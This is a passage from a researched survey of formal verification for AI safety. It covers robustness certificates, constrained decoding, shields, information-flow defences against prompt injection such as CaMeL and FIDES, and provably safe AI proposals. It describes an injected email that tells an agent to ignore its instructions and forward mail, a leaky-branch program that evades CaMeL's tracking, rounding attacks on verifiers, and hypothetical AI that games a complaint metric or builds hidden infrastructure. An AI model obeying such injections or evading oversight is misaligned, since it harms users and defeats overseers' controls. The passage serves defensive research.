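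One competition benchmark has two transformers that classify images, with two or three layers and at most 76,000 weights each. Another includes transformers that generate images, and its networks have up to 68 million weights but only five inputs. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had 175 billion weights, more than 2,500 times as many as the largest of these. Language models also generate text one word at a time, with each word affecting the next, while these proofs cover a single label.

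*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends certificates to the internal parts of language models up to about the size of OpenAI's early model GPT-2. In a test on a very small model, two attention heads (separate units within an attention layer) had the same results when the test allowed every change within a fixed distance, but different results when it used changes based on actual paraphrases. This suggests that the choice of the region of allowed changes can matter as much as the precision of the bounds.

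### Certificates that fail because of rounding

Many verifiers reason about exact real numbers, but networks run on floating-point numbers, which have limited precision. A 32-bit floating-point number can't represent 16,777,217, so adding 1 to 16,777,216 in this format gives 16,777,216. Subtracting 16,777,216 then gives 0, whereas doing the subtraction before adding 1 gives 1. GPUs may add numbers in different orders, so the same network can give slightly different outputs on different machines.

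In 2020 Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed that attackers could exploit this. They adjusted the brightness of images until an exact verifier could only just prove the network robust. Searching near the edge of the permitted region, they then found images that the running network labelled differently, even though the verifier had ruled this out. They also constructed networks whose weights made a second, incomplete verifier give wrong results. The mathematics behind the verifiers was sound, but it assumed that the network used exact arithmetic.

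The competition has had the same difficulty. In 2025 the organisers found counterexamples that violated a property on one computer but not on another. In 2026 they ran every counterexample in a fixed software environment. If the network's output missed the condition for a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still got full points, but the organisers did not use the counterexample to reject another tool's proof. Two tools can therefore both earn points on the same property, one for a proof and the other for a near-counterexample.

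A verifier can avoid this problem by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, and by allowing for any order of addition. This widens the ranges, so the verifier can prove fewer properties. PyRAT, which came third, accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor.

### Small distances and harmful behaviour

A robustness certificate shows only that the label stays the same near one input, not that the label is right. For example, a network that labels every image "cat" is robust at every distance. A certified accuracy of 66% applies only to the test images, and each new image needs its own proof.

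Distance is also a poor measure of whether two inputs mean the same thing. If an image of black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, moves sideways by one pixel, every pixel value changes by the maximum amount but the image looks the same. Wing argues that robustness should cover changes such as rotating or darkening an image. Researchers can verify robustness to some of these changes, but they have to describe each type mathematically, and an attacker can choose a type they didn't describe.

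This is harder for text, because changing a single letter turns "now" into "not", while two requests for the same dangerous instructions may have no words in common. Verifiers usually work with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words or sentences. One competition benchmark, safeNLP, includes a small network that detects when users ask whether they are talking to a machine. For each question, the benchmark defines a box around the embeddings of generated paraphrases. The verifier tries to prove that the network gives the right label everywhere in the box.

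A proof here covers infinitely many points, but a paraphrase that the designers didn't think of may fall outside the box. The box may also include sentences with a different meaning. The proof doesn't cover the language model that produces the embeddings, which is much larger than the verified network.

Proofs can establish much more when the inputs are a few physical quantities. Another benchmark, cersyve, covers control tasks with two to six such quantities. A network defines a set of safe states, and the verifier checks that every state in the set obeys the safety rule and that every step from a state in the set stays in the set. By the same induction used for the two bank accounts, the machine then obeys the rule at every later step, provided it starts in the set and the model of its physics is accurate.

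A similar proof for a language model would need a mathematical definition of harmful text. Whether instructions are harmful can depend on who is asking, what they already know and what they do next, and none of this information is in the weights. A model that gave dangerous instructions for every prompt within distance ε of a given prompt would satisfy local robustness.

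## Restricting what a model can output and do

Engineers can put ordinary software around a language model without proving anything about the model or defining harmful text mathematically. This software limits which outputs the model can produce or which of its actions take effect, much as an operating system confines an unverified program. Its rules can cover only things that software can check, such as the format of an answer or the source of an email address.

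### Constrained decoding

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) defines the model as a function that takes the text so far and gives each possible next token a probability. The program that runs the model picks a token at random using these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats until it picks a token that marks the end.

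Constrained decoding gives a token zero probability if it can't lead to a valid output. Suppose a bank uses a model to review payments and needs the answers in JSON, a common data format. Its grammar allows only two answers, `{"approve": true}` and `{"approve": false}`. The model has written `{"approve": ` so far, and the next token might be one of these:

| Next token | Model's probability | Can lead to a valid output? | New probability |
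|---|---|---|---|
| `yes` | 0.50 | No | 0 |
| `true` | 0.24 | Yes | 0.80 |
| `maybe` | 0.15 | No | 0 |
| `false` | 0.06 | Yes | 0.20 |
| `}` | 0.05 | No | 0 |

The valid tokens' probabilities add up to 0.30, so dividing each by 0.30 makes them add up to 1. If `tr` were also a token, the decoder would allow it, because `ue` could follow.

More generally, let L be the set of valid outputs. After the text s, the decoder allows a token t only if

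there is a text r such that s + t + r is in L.

The empty text can be extended to a valid output, and every permitted token preserves this property, so by induction the text can always become valid. The decoder allows the end token only if the text so far, s, is in L, the set of valid outputs. Any finished output is therefore in L, whatever the model's weights are. This guarantee is structural, as long as the decoder implements the grammar correctly. But it is a safety property, so it doesn't ensure that the model ever finishes.

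The grammar doesn't ensure that the answer is right either. It allows `{"approve": true}` even when the payment is fraudulent. It can also hide uncertainty. The model gave `maybe` a probability of 0.15, but the bank's software will receive only true or false.

### Code that has to pass a type checker

Mündler, He and colleagues (2025) applied this method to TypeScript in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*. An ordinary type checker works only on finished programs, so they built one for a large part of the language that determines whether a partial program can still become well typed.

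In one of the paper's examples, a model has stored a number in the variable `num` and has just written `parseInt(num`. `parseInt` requires text, so when CodeLlama 34B continued with `, 10)` without constraints, the program did not compile. The new checker searches for operations that turn a number into text and finds `num.toString()`, so it rejects `, 10)` and allows `.toString`.

Checking every token in the vocabulary at each step was so slow that every test program timed out. A faster method lets the model pick a token first and checks only that one. If the token is invalid, its probability is set to zero and the model picks again, which leaves the final probabilities the same as checking every token would. With one small model, the first choice was valid 99.4% of the time.

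The tests covered six models and two collections of short programming problems, HumanEval and MBPP. When the models wrote programs from descriptions, the type constraints removed 74.8% of compilation errors on HumanEval and 56.0% on MBPP. Perfect syntax checking would have removed only 9.0% and 4.8%. The type constraints increased the median time per program by 39% on HumanEval and 52% on MBPP.

The share of programs that passed their tests rose much less, by 3.5% in relative terms. The best model, Qwen2.5 32B, went from 79.6% to 81.8% on HumanEval. Twenty-six programs from Gemma 2 27B compiled only because of the constraints, and nine of those still gave wrong results.

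Some compilation errors also remained because the model never finished. In one case, the checker stopped CodeLlama from using an operation that didn't exist. The model generated a valid one instead, then kept adding operations until it ran out of time.

### Shields

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trying actions and receiving rewards, so it may try a dangerous action before it learns to avoid it. A shield is a separate component that blocks such actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes two kinds of shield. One gives the program a list of safe actions to choose from, and the other checks the action the program has chosen and replaces it only if it is unsafe.

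The paper uses a water tank as an example. In a simplified version, the tank holds 10 litres and must never overflow or run dry. The level rises by 1 or 2 litres per step while the valve is open, and falls by at most 1 litre while it is closed. After opening the valve, the controller must leave it open for three steps.

Opening the valve at 8 litres will certainly make the tank overflow, because the valve then has to stay open for two more steps. A shield that checked only the next level would allow it, since that level is at most 10, so the shield has to account for later steps too. To build it, a program starts with all the states that obey the rule. It removes any state where every available action might lead outside the remaining set, and repeats this until there is nothing left to remove.

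In every remaining state, the controller has at least one action that keeps the system in the set, however the water flows. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) describes this as a game that the controller can always win against its environment. In the tank example, the shield permits opening the valve only at 4 litres or less, because three steps can add 6 litres.

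The safe set is an invariant, so even a badly trained learner can't leave it. But the proof is about a model of the tank. If someone fits a stronger pump that adds 3 litres per step, the shield will still permit opening the valve at 4 litres, and the tank will overflow. The designer could have allowed for 3 litres per step from the start, but this more cautious model would leave the learner with fewer choices, because the shield would then permit opening the valve only at 1 litre.

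*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a tool that generates the model from a simulated grid world and computes the shield once, before training. In one of these worlds the floor is slippery, so the agent might slide into lava whatever it does. The shield there uses the probability of reaching the lava and a chosen threshold, so its guarantee is probabilistic. The model can be exact because a simulation's code defines everything that can happen in it, but no such definition exists for a street or an email inbox.

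### Prompt injection

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as functions that read email or send money. When the model requests a tool call, the surrounding program runs it and adds the result to the text the model reads next. In a prompt injection attack, some of that text makes the model follow an attacker's instructions instead of the user's.

In an example from *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), a user asks an agent to summarise recent emails about Project X and send the summary to their manager. One of the emails contains an instruction to ignore the agent's existing instructions and send the top email in the mailbox to an outside address. The agent has permission to read and send email, so if it obeys, it becomes a confused deputy.

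Developers train models to ignore such instructions and add filters that look for them. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which attackers bypassed a combination of two of these defences every time, and 12 other defences with similar ease. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues that developers should treat the model as an unreliable component and make the whole system secure despite it.

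Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, recommends assuming that anyone who gets text into a model's input controls everything the model does next. In 2023 he had proposed using two models and giving untrusted text only to the one that can't call tools.

### An email request in CaMeL

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, develops this idea. One of its authors is Christoph Kern, who also worked on Google's types for web pages. For the request about Project X, a privileged model might write this program:

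```python
emails = search_emails("Project X")
summary = ask_quarantined_model("Summarise the progress", emails)
send_email(to=get_manager_address(), body=summary)
```

1. The privileged model writes the program from the user's request and a description of the tools. It hasn't seen any emails.
2. CaMeL's interpreter, the software that runs the program, fetches the emails and labels them as untrusted.
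3. A quarantined model reads the emails and writes the summary. It has no tools, so if it obeys the attacker, it can only write a different summary. The interpreter labels the summary as untrusted too, because it came from the emails.
4. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks the policy for `send_email`. Suppose the policy requires a trusted recipient. The manager's address came from the company directory, so the interpreter sends the email.

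The attacker's text can't add a step to the program, because the privileged model finished writing the program before the emails were opened. Google's defence against SQL injection also fixes the query in advance, so that an attacker's text can't add to it.

Keeping the program fixed is not always enough. If the user asks the agent to send a report to the address in Alice's last email, an attacker who can forge that email can change the address without changing the program. The interpreter has recorded that the address came from an email, so it can still prevent the attack by blocking the call or asking the user whether to proceed.

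The privileged model can't see the emails its program will handle. It can write conditions into the program, but it must write every branch in advance. It also needs the format of each tool's results beforehand, whereas an ordinary agent can look at the results themselves. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of agents, found that the agents needed full descriptions of these formats to work reasonably well.

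### CaMeL's security and costs

AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, has 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings: an office, a bank, a travel service and the messaging app Slack. In tests by Costa and colleagues, an undefended agent based on GPT-4o completed an average of 84% of the tasks, but 152 attacks succeeded.

Two other teams ran CaMeL on AgentDojo with its policies switched on. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks when there was no attack. In *Kairos* (2026), which used GPT-4.1, 0.4% of attacks succeeded and CaMeL completed 37% of tasks under attack. Both teams were presenting rival systems, and the SecureClaw team had to adapt CaMeL's code to its tests, so CaMeL might do better with more careful preparation.

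Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, compared CaMeL with and without its policies on the banking tasks. With GPT-5.2, CaMeL completed 67% of task runs without the policies and 37.5% with them. No attack succeeded with the policies on, but even without them, attacks succeeded in only 5 of 622 attacked runs across the two models tested.

In about two thirds of the task and attack combinations, the program written for the user never calls the tool that the attacker needs. Writing the program in advance therefore stops most attacks on this benchmark. The policies stop the few that remain, but they also cause much of the loss in completed tasks. Some tasks can't succeed under such policies. For example, paying a bill using details from a file requires a trusted action based on untrusted text.

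One of the five successful attacks shows why the policies are still necessary. The user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. The privileged model wrote a program with a branch for every tool, so the text in the file could still determine the action.

CaMeL also uses more computation. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that it used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent for the median task. Agents that operate a computer through its screen need longer plans because the privileged model has to prepare for many possible windows and menus. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), 17 computer-use tasks cost $5.40, and extra checks on what the agent saw raised the cost to as much as $18.37.

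Good test results for newer models don't show that these restrictions are unnecessary. *aiAuthZ* (2026) tested two current models on AgentDojo's banking tasks with no defence, and neither fell for any of 20 attacks. With 20 independent trials, the true success rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. The attacks were also a fixed, published set, and a real attacker can keep trying new ones.

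### Leaks in CaMeL's tracking

CaMeL has no proof that its interpreter tracks data correctly, and Garby and colleagues found several gaps. In one, inserting an untrusted value into a longer piece of text made the value trusted. Another involves programs like this one, in which the balance is secret:

```python
low = True
rich = True
if balance > 10000: low = False
if low: rich = False
if rich: send_email(to=stranger, body="hello")
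```

Suppose the balance is 20,000. The third line changes `low` and labels it secret. The assignment on the fourth line doesn't run, so `rich` keeps its public label. The interpreter then sends the email, because the last condition contains only public data. If the balance is 5,000, the fourth line sets `rich` to False and no email goes out. The stranger can therefore tell whether the balance is above 10,000.

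An interpreter that follows only one run can't label an assignment it skips. The type system by Volpano and colleagues would reject this program because it examines both branches. An attacker would need the privileged model to write such a program, which is unlikely if the user makes an honest request. The error with inserted text seems more worrying, because ordinary programs routinely insert values into text.

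CaMeL can also leak secrets through its retries. If a program fails, the privileged model writes another one, and whether a policy blocked the first attempt may depend on a secret. One attempt reveals at most one bit this way, but repeated attempts can reveal the whole secret. *SPA* (2026) avoids this by calling its planner only once per request and never passing it errors or results, so the planner can't correct its mistakes.

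### FIDES

Microsoft's FIDES, built by Costa and colleagues, lets the planning model see some results as it works. Every piece of data has an integrity label, which is trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, which lists who may read the data. When the agent combines data, the result is untrusted if any part was. Only people who could read every part may read the result, so if A, B and C can read one document and B, C and D can read another, only B and C can read a summary of both.

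Nobody can reliably determine which parts of the input a language model used. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) notes that a model may paraphrase, summarise or translate an attacker's text, which defeats tools that track exact copies. FIDES therefore gives a model's output the combined labels of everything the model read. This is sound, but a single untrusted email can make everything the agent does afterwards untrusted.

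FIDES delays this by hiding untrusted results in variables and showing the planning model only their names. The planning model can pass a variable to a tool or query a quarantined model about its contents. It can also open the variable, but its later decisions then count as untrusted, and the policy blocks them from triggering important actions.

The designers also use constrained decoding to limit what untrusted text can influence. Suppose a user wants the agent to create a calendar event if any email requests a meeting. The quarantined model reads the emails and must answer true or false. The planning model can see this answer, and a policy may let the planning model act on it, because one bit can't contain an instruction. An attacker can still make the answer wrong. Longer answers are riskier, and Willison doubts that even a 30-character limit on names is safe, because an attacker could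 fit a misleading command into a name that short.

With policies on, FIDES stopped every attack that the researchers judged to be real. This table shows the percentage of AgentDojo tasks completed with GPT-4o when there was no attack:

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Simple agent with labels and policies | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
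| FIDES with policies | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Hiding results did better than the simple agent on everything except the travel tasks, where policies rarely blocked anything and GPT-4o often misused the variables. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. But a stronger model can't complete tasks that the policy forbids. *Twin Agent* (2026) adds that passing enough information through a narrow channel is hard, because the quarantined model has to compress a lot of text when the planner may need only a small part of it.

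FIDES guarantees less than noninterference. It blocks direct flows of secret data to people who are not allowed to read it, but an observer might still learn something from which tools the agent calls and in what order. Costa and colleagues considered noninterference too restrictive because it would essentially stop an agent from taking any publicly visible action after reading a secret.

### Two successors from 2026

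Many agents ask the user to approve every important action, and labels can reduce the number of requests. PRUDENTIA, which Kolluri and colleagues at Microsoft built on FIDES, gives the planning model the policies so that it can take them into account. With OpenAI's o3-mini, PRUDENTIA completed 59.1% of AgentDojo tasks without any user approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for an agent without labels.

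PRUDENTIA can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data, which means declaring it trusted. If an email contains a to-do list with 10 items, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving 10 actions. This saves time but makes a mistake more harmful, because an attack hidden in an endorsed email can trigger actions without further approval.

Garby and colleagues address the lack of a proof with LLMbda, a small programming language for agents. They proved in Lean that every LLMbda program satisfies a form of noninterference. This form concerns the probabilities of outputs, because a model's answers are random, and it ignores information leaked by whether a program finishes. The proof covers programs that the model writes while the agent is running, and it applies to the interpreter that actually runs them.

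The Randori agent first tests its program on made-up data, so errors at this stage can't reveal real secrets. With GPT-5.2, it completed 75% of runs on the banking tasks, twice as many as CaMeL with policies. Attacks succeeded in two of the 1,296 attacked runs across three models.

Randori does well partly because the model can endorse data itself when it writes the program. When it couldn't, the completion rate with one model fell from 75% to 62.5%. If a program endorses nothing, the theorem holds even when an attacker controls the model that wrote it, because the program can act only through trusted tools that check labels. This is the strongest guarantee of any system here, but it requires developers to label every source correctly and put the right checks in every tool.

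### False content, wrong labels and tired users

All these designs aim to prevent untrusted text from determining an agent's actions, but they don't check whether the text is true. In the Project X example, a malicious email could make the quarantined model write an empty or false summary, and the agent would send it to the right manager. Similarly, in both successful attacks on Randori, the user had asked the agent to make a payment described in a text file, the attacker replaced the file with a different payment request, and the agent endorsed it and paid.

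The policies also depend on correct labels. For the FIDES tests, the researchers labelled a type of data as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. This tests the mechanism clearly, but someone who deploys a real agent doesn't have a list of future attacks. In one banking task, a user asked the agent to change their password if it saw a suspicious transaction. The system treated transaction amounts as trusted, and the agent changed the password because one amount was large. But the sender of a payment chooses its amount, so an outsider might be able to trigger the change.

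Policies can be too strict as well. In the *aiAuthZ* tests, a list of permitted payees blocked a legitimate payment to a new payee, and the share of tasks completed fell from 100% to 80%. A company that finds such failures annoying may loosen the policy until it no longer stops attacks.

FIDES, CaMeL and PRUDENTIA assume that the user, the planning model and the tools are trustworthy. An attacker who writes a tool's description can therefore put instructions where the planning model will read them. Even without an attacker, the planning model may misunderstand a request and delete the wrong file. The FIDES proof also doesn't cover information that leaks through timing or the length of network messages.

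When a policy blocks an action, most of these systems can ask the user to approve it. The PRUDENTIA experiments assume that users approve legitimate actions and reject attacks. But Kolluri and colleagues warn of confirmation fatigue, in which people see so many requests that they start approving them without reading. An attacker may also be able to influence how the request appears to the user. The system carries out any forbidden action the user approves, so the guarantee for those actions depends on the user's attention.

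## Proposals for provably safe AI systems

To prove that an AI system never causes harm, someone would have to define harm and describe the world in which the system acts. Some researchers propose writing rules for what the system must not cause, building a mathematical model of its surroundings, and proving that the system obeys the rules in that model. The most ambitious version would use hardware that runs only programs with a proof of safety.

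### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) gave the name "guaranteed safe AI" to a family of approaches that several research groups had developed separately. The paper has 17 authors, including Seshia and Wing, who had both written about how hard it is to specify what a neural network should do.

A guaranteed safe system has four parts. The policy, which may be a neural network, chooses actions. The world model describes mathematically how those actions affect the system's surroundings. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable. Finally, the verifier calculates how well the policy meets the specification in the model. If M is a set of possible world models, the verifier might prove that

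for every model m in M, Pr[the policy violates the specification in m] ≤ δ.

The guarantee is structural if δ is 0 and probabilistic if δ is a small positive number. The structural guarantee assumes, among other things, that some model in M describes the real world correctly. Dalrymple and colleagues want society to decide how large δ may be, much as regulators set acceptable risks for nuclear power plants.

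A robustness certificate relates a network's inputs to its outputs. With the world model, a proof can also cover what happens after the output.

### A guarantee for a tank controller

Suppose a neural network controls the water flowing into a tank that must never hold more than 100 litres. The four parts could be:

- **Policy:** once a minute, the network reads a level sensor and lets in f(s) litres, where s is the reading and f(s) is between 0 and 5.
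- **World model:** the level changes from x to x + f(s) − w. People draw off w litres, which can be any amount from 0 to 3. The reading s is within 2 litres of the true level x.
- **Specification:** x never exceeds 100.
- **Verifier:** a program that proves f(s) ≤ max(0, 98 − s) for every possible reading s.

This is enough to keep the tank from overflowing. If the reading s is 98 or less, the true level is at most s + 2, and adding up to 98 − s litres brings it to at most 100. If the reading is above 98, no water flows in. By induction, a tank that starts with at most 100 litres never exceeds 100. The network has only one input, so existing tools can easily check it. If it let in 1.2 litres at a reading of 97.5, the verifier would report a counterexample, because the true level could be 99.5 and rise to 100.7.

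Sensors sometimes fail, of course. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a simple way to allow for this. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε in each step, a policy proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If ε is one in 10 million per minute, the chance of an overflow is at most about 1 in 6,900 over a day and 5% over a year. The proof can't supply ε, which has to come from data about sensors.

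They also recommend monitoring the system for signs that the model is wrong. In this model, the reading can rise by at most f(s) + 4 litres in a minute, so if it rises by more, a simple backup controller should close the valve. Other systems, such as self-driving cars, need a more elaborate backup, because switching off a car's controller on a motorway would be dangerous.

### Levels of assurance

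Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each part by how much safety they would provide if they worked. The levels in one part's ranking don't correspond to those in another's.

| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Trained black-box simulator | Human judges' intuitions | Improvised tests |
| 2 | Machine-learned causal models, tested against human-made ones | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | Standard set of tests |
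| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for limited properties | Tests with randomised details |
| 4 | Models proved to follow from physical laws | Logic that uses neural networks to recognise some concepts | Fuzzing based on outputs |
| 5 | None, because the rule must hold in every possible world | Parts written by AI and audited by people | Fuzzing that also uses internal states |
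| 6 | | Hand-written rules for comprehensive properties | Search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything people want, in every context | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | Level 7, with known coverage after a finite time |
| 9 | | | Sound limit on the chance of failure |
| 10 | | | Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to read |

According to the paper, a strong guarantee requires a verifier at level 8 or above. The tank example has a level 9 verifier, a level 3 specification, and a world model that reaches level 3 if experts audit it. The paper puts hand-built engineering models at level 4 or 5, which seems generous because engineers rarely derive such models from fundamental physics.

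A strong verifier can't make up for a weak model. If the model is a black-box simulator (level 1), even a perfect proof would show only that the policy is safe in the simulator.

The paper's suggested applications range from translating C into Rust to stabilising the climate. For the translator, people can write down the world model because it consists mainly of the permitted inputs and what an attacker can do. For a household robot, the specification includes "ensuring no harm comes to humans", which someone still has to define.

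### Machines that act only on proofs

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) made a stronger proposal that would apply to the chips that run AI and to other dangerous equipment, such as DNA synthesisers and military drones. It builds on proof-carrying code, which George Necula developed in the 1990s. A program arrives with a proof that it obeys the receiving computer's rules. The computer checks the proof before running the program, so it doesn't matter who wrote the program.

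Tegmark and Omohundro propose letting an AI write both a program and its proof, but not the checker. Secure hardware would run the checker and block any action that lacks a valid proof. They call this rule, together with the hardware that enforces it, a provable contract. Other contracts would govern changes to the rules, for example by requiring a vote.

In the proposal's example, a terrorist group tries to use AI to design and spread a virus. The design software would not produce an unsafe design, and the data centre would not run uncertified software. Even if the group got past both, the DNA synthesiser and the drones would each require a proof of safety.

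Tegmark and Omohundro argue that only mathematical proof can guarantee control of a very powerful AI. They reason that a computer has finitely many states, so if no proof exists that it obeys a rule, some sequence of steps must break the rule, and a powerful AI might find that sequence. This is correct for a mathematical model of a computer, but Rowhammer can make a real computer break a rule that its model obeys. A system can also be safe enough without an absolute proof, as when an attacker would have to guess a 128-bit key. The contracts they propose would use digital signatures, which have no absolute proof of security either.

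Hardware is another difficulty. Tegmark and Omohundro cite Intel's secure enclaves as an early version of the hardware they need, but researchers have since forged attestations on Intel servers using cheap circuit boards. A chip could erase its keys when it detects tampering, but an attacker might trigger the erasure deliberately to disable the machine. The proposal also requires every supplier of powerful hardware to take part. In the discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a commenter pointed out that a hostile AI could build its own hidden infrastructure, and Omohundro agreed that this was potentially a huge problem until all AIs ran on proven hardware.

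### AI that writes programs instead of acting

Tegmark and Omohundro don't expect the verified systems to be neural networks, which they consider too messy to verify. They think neural networks are better than other software at learning but have no special advantage once they have learned. An AI could therefore discover how to do a task and then write an ordinary program to do it, along with a proof. Alternatively, a second AI could examine a trained network and turn what it has learned into a program.

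In a talk called *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark described what he called a toy example of the second method. A network learned to add numbers, an automated tool turned it into Python code, and his team proved in the verification language Dafny that the code adds any numbers correctly. Addition has an exact definition to prove the code against, but a program extracted from a network that recognises pedestrians would still have no specification.

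In another talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the maintainer of the testing tool Hypothesis welcomes verified software but doubts that it can replace general AI. He expects machine learning to keep outperforming explicit programs at the tasks it does best. He adds that people can easily turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and doing what it says. Proofs about the individual programs the tool writes wouldn't cover their combined effects.

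The idea works better for conventional software. In *Open tools and standards for scaling software verification*, Tegmark (2026) presents Signal Shot, a project his foundation helps run to verify the Signal app. Coding agents can write the project's proofs, but people write the specifications.

### Safeguarded AI in Britain

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) began the largest attempt to build guaranteed safe AI in mid-2024, with Dalrymple as director and a budget of £59 million. ARIA originally planned a "gatekeeper", an AI that would use world models and proofs to limit the risks of other AI agents. ARIA hoped for quantitative guarantees like those people expect in nuclear power and passenger aviation.

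ARIA funded nine teams to work on applications. According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), one team planned to use groups of learning agents to coordinate electric cars, heat pumps and batteries on the power grid. Another team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of their processes.

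The programme then changed direction. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that he had stopped a competition to fund specialised machine learning because general AI models were improving faster than he had expected, and he thought they would soon have most of the necessary abilities anyway. Ammann, who has replaced him as director, says in the programme's revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that £18 million went to verification tools instead. Ammann also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before.

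According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page, the agency cancelled a second round of funding for physical applications and made cybersecurity its main focus. The original plan assumed that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, and ARIA says events have disproved this. The nine existing projects were to continue until their scheduled end.

The new toolkit is meant to let many AI agents build models and proofs together. One planned component is a database that can require a proof before it stores a new theorem. Others would help people examine specifications and look for hidden assumptions. Much of this was still only planned in May 2026, and the programme runs until the end of 2027. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control. seL4 and other verified components set a good precedent when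 they withstood sustained attacks in an American military research project that included a helicopter.

In a call that closed in July 2026, ARIA asked for proposals to build verified components and proposals to attack them. It opened a further round in September, with decisions due on 30 November.

ARIA made these changes because of the speed of AI progress and the politics of deployment, so they don't show that world models fail. However, the programme has postponed its hardest test, which was to guarantee the behaviour of an AI that controls a complicated physical system.

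### Objections that better provers can answer

The effort needed to write proofs used to be a strong objection to provably safe AI. In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro admitted that AI couldn't yet verify software automatically on the scale they needed. The AI-written proofs of 2026 have largely removed this objection for software with a clear specification.

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) predicted that AI would not help much with serious AI threats until it was superintelligent, which would be too late. This already looks too pessimistic for software security. But Dickson accepted that AI would get better at proving theorems. His main concern was building models and specifications, and the new proofs provide much less evidence about that.

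The size of neural networks is a harder problem. The Hypothesis maintainer argues that even a model with a few billion weights is far too large for verification tools, and every network in the 2026 verification competition was much smaller. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the verifier doesn't have to examine the network. An AI could propose an hour's valve settings for the tank, with a proof that they can't cause an overflow. The verifier would need only the settings, the proof and the world model. A shield can likewise block unsafe actions without examining the learner.

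Ammann's plan also relies on certificates, mathematical objects that are hard to find but easier to check. One kind is a function that assigns a number to every state of a machine, and this number falls at each step until the machine reaches a safe state. A neural network can learn the function, and a separate checker then confirms that the number always falls. Better AI makes certificates easier to find, so it also helps with this part of the scaling problem.

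Young objects in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that even simplified versions of the problem of an AI verifying its own meaning are NP-complete. Verifying ReLU networks is also NP-complete, but tools still solve many useful cases.

### The dispute over defining harm

A prover cannot determine what the specification should be. Tegmark and Omohundro want DNA design software to produce only designs that are "provably safe for humans". Dickson replies that predicting the effects of a new virus would require simulating the virus and an entire human body over several years.

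A critic of Dickson's post says he attacks the wrong proposal, because Dalrymple and colleagues suggest synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens. That rule is much easier to guarantee, since a machine could compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences, and engineers could prove that it never makes anything that matches. But in the same paper, they also propose rejecting any sequence that could be used to make something harmful to health. Dickson's objection is strong against this broader rule, and the narrow rule doesn't protect anyone from a new virus that isn't on the list.

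Defining harm is difficult even when every system involved is software. Another commenter asks how to prove that a program will never send a series of ordinary requests that happens to trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database. The specification would have to cover the weaknesses of every system the program might contact. Omohundro proposes protecting the targets instead, by having the database's owner prove that no series of requests will corrupt it, whoever sends them. This is a good answer for databases, which people can redesign, but it doesn't work for human bodies or public opinion.

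Designers can also use a measurable substitute for harm, such as the number of complaints about a chatbot. A system that plans well might then lower that number by discouraging people from complaining. Designers could instead learn the specification from human choices, but Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that even unlimited data often fits several sets of preferences. AI could help by finding cases where two draft specifications conflict. People would still have to choose between the drafts, and Ammann lists combining the preferences of different groups as an open problem.

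### World models that are wrong in unknown ways

The Hypothesis maintainer objects that a world model only moves the problem, because someone then has to show that the model matches reality. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety method depends on assumptions about the world, and that a model at least makes them explicit so that other people can check them. They also recommend using sets of models. For human behaviour, which nobody can predict exactly, the verifier can consider every action in a wide range. The tank's model, for example, lets people draw any amount of water from 0 to 3 litres.

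A wider set makes the guarantee more reliable but harder to achieve. Suppose rain can add up to 1 litre a minute to the tank. If nobody draws water, the tank eventually overflows even with the valve closed, so no controller can meet the specification. Engineers would have to install a drain. The failed proof would reveal this design fault only if someone had considered rain.

The formula (1 − ε)ⁿ has the same weakness. Data can give a reasonable value of ε for sensor failures, but not for a cause nobody has considered. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that people may drive more aggressively around self-driving cars once they get used to them, which would make earlier road tests misleading. This change could also invalidate a world model based on how people drove before.

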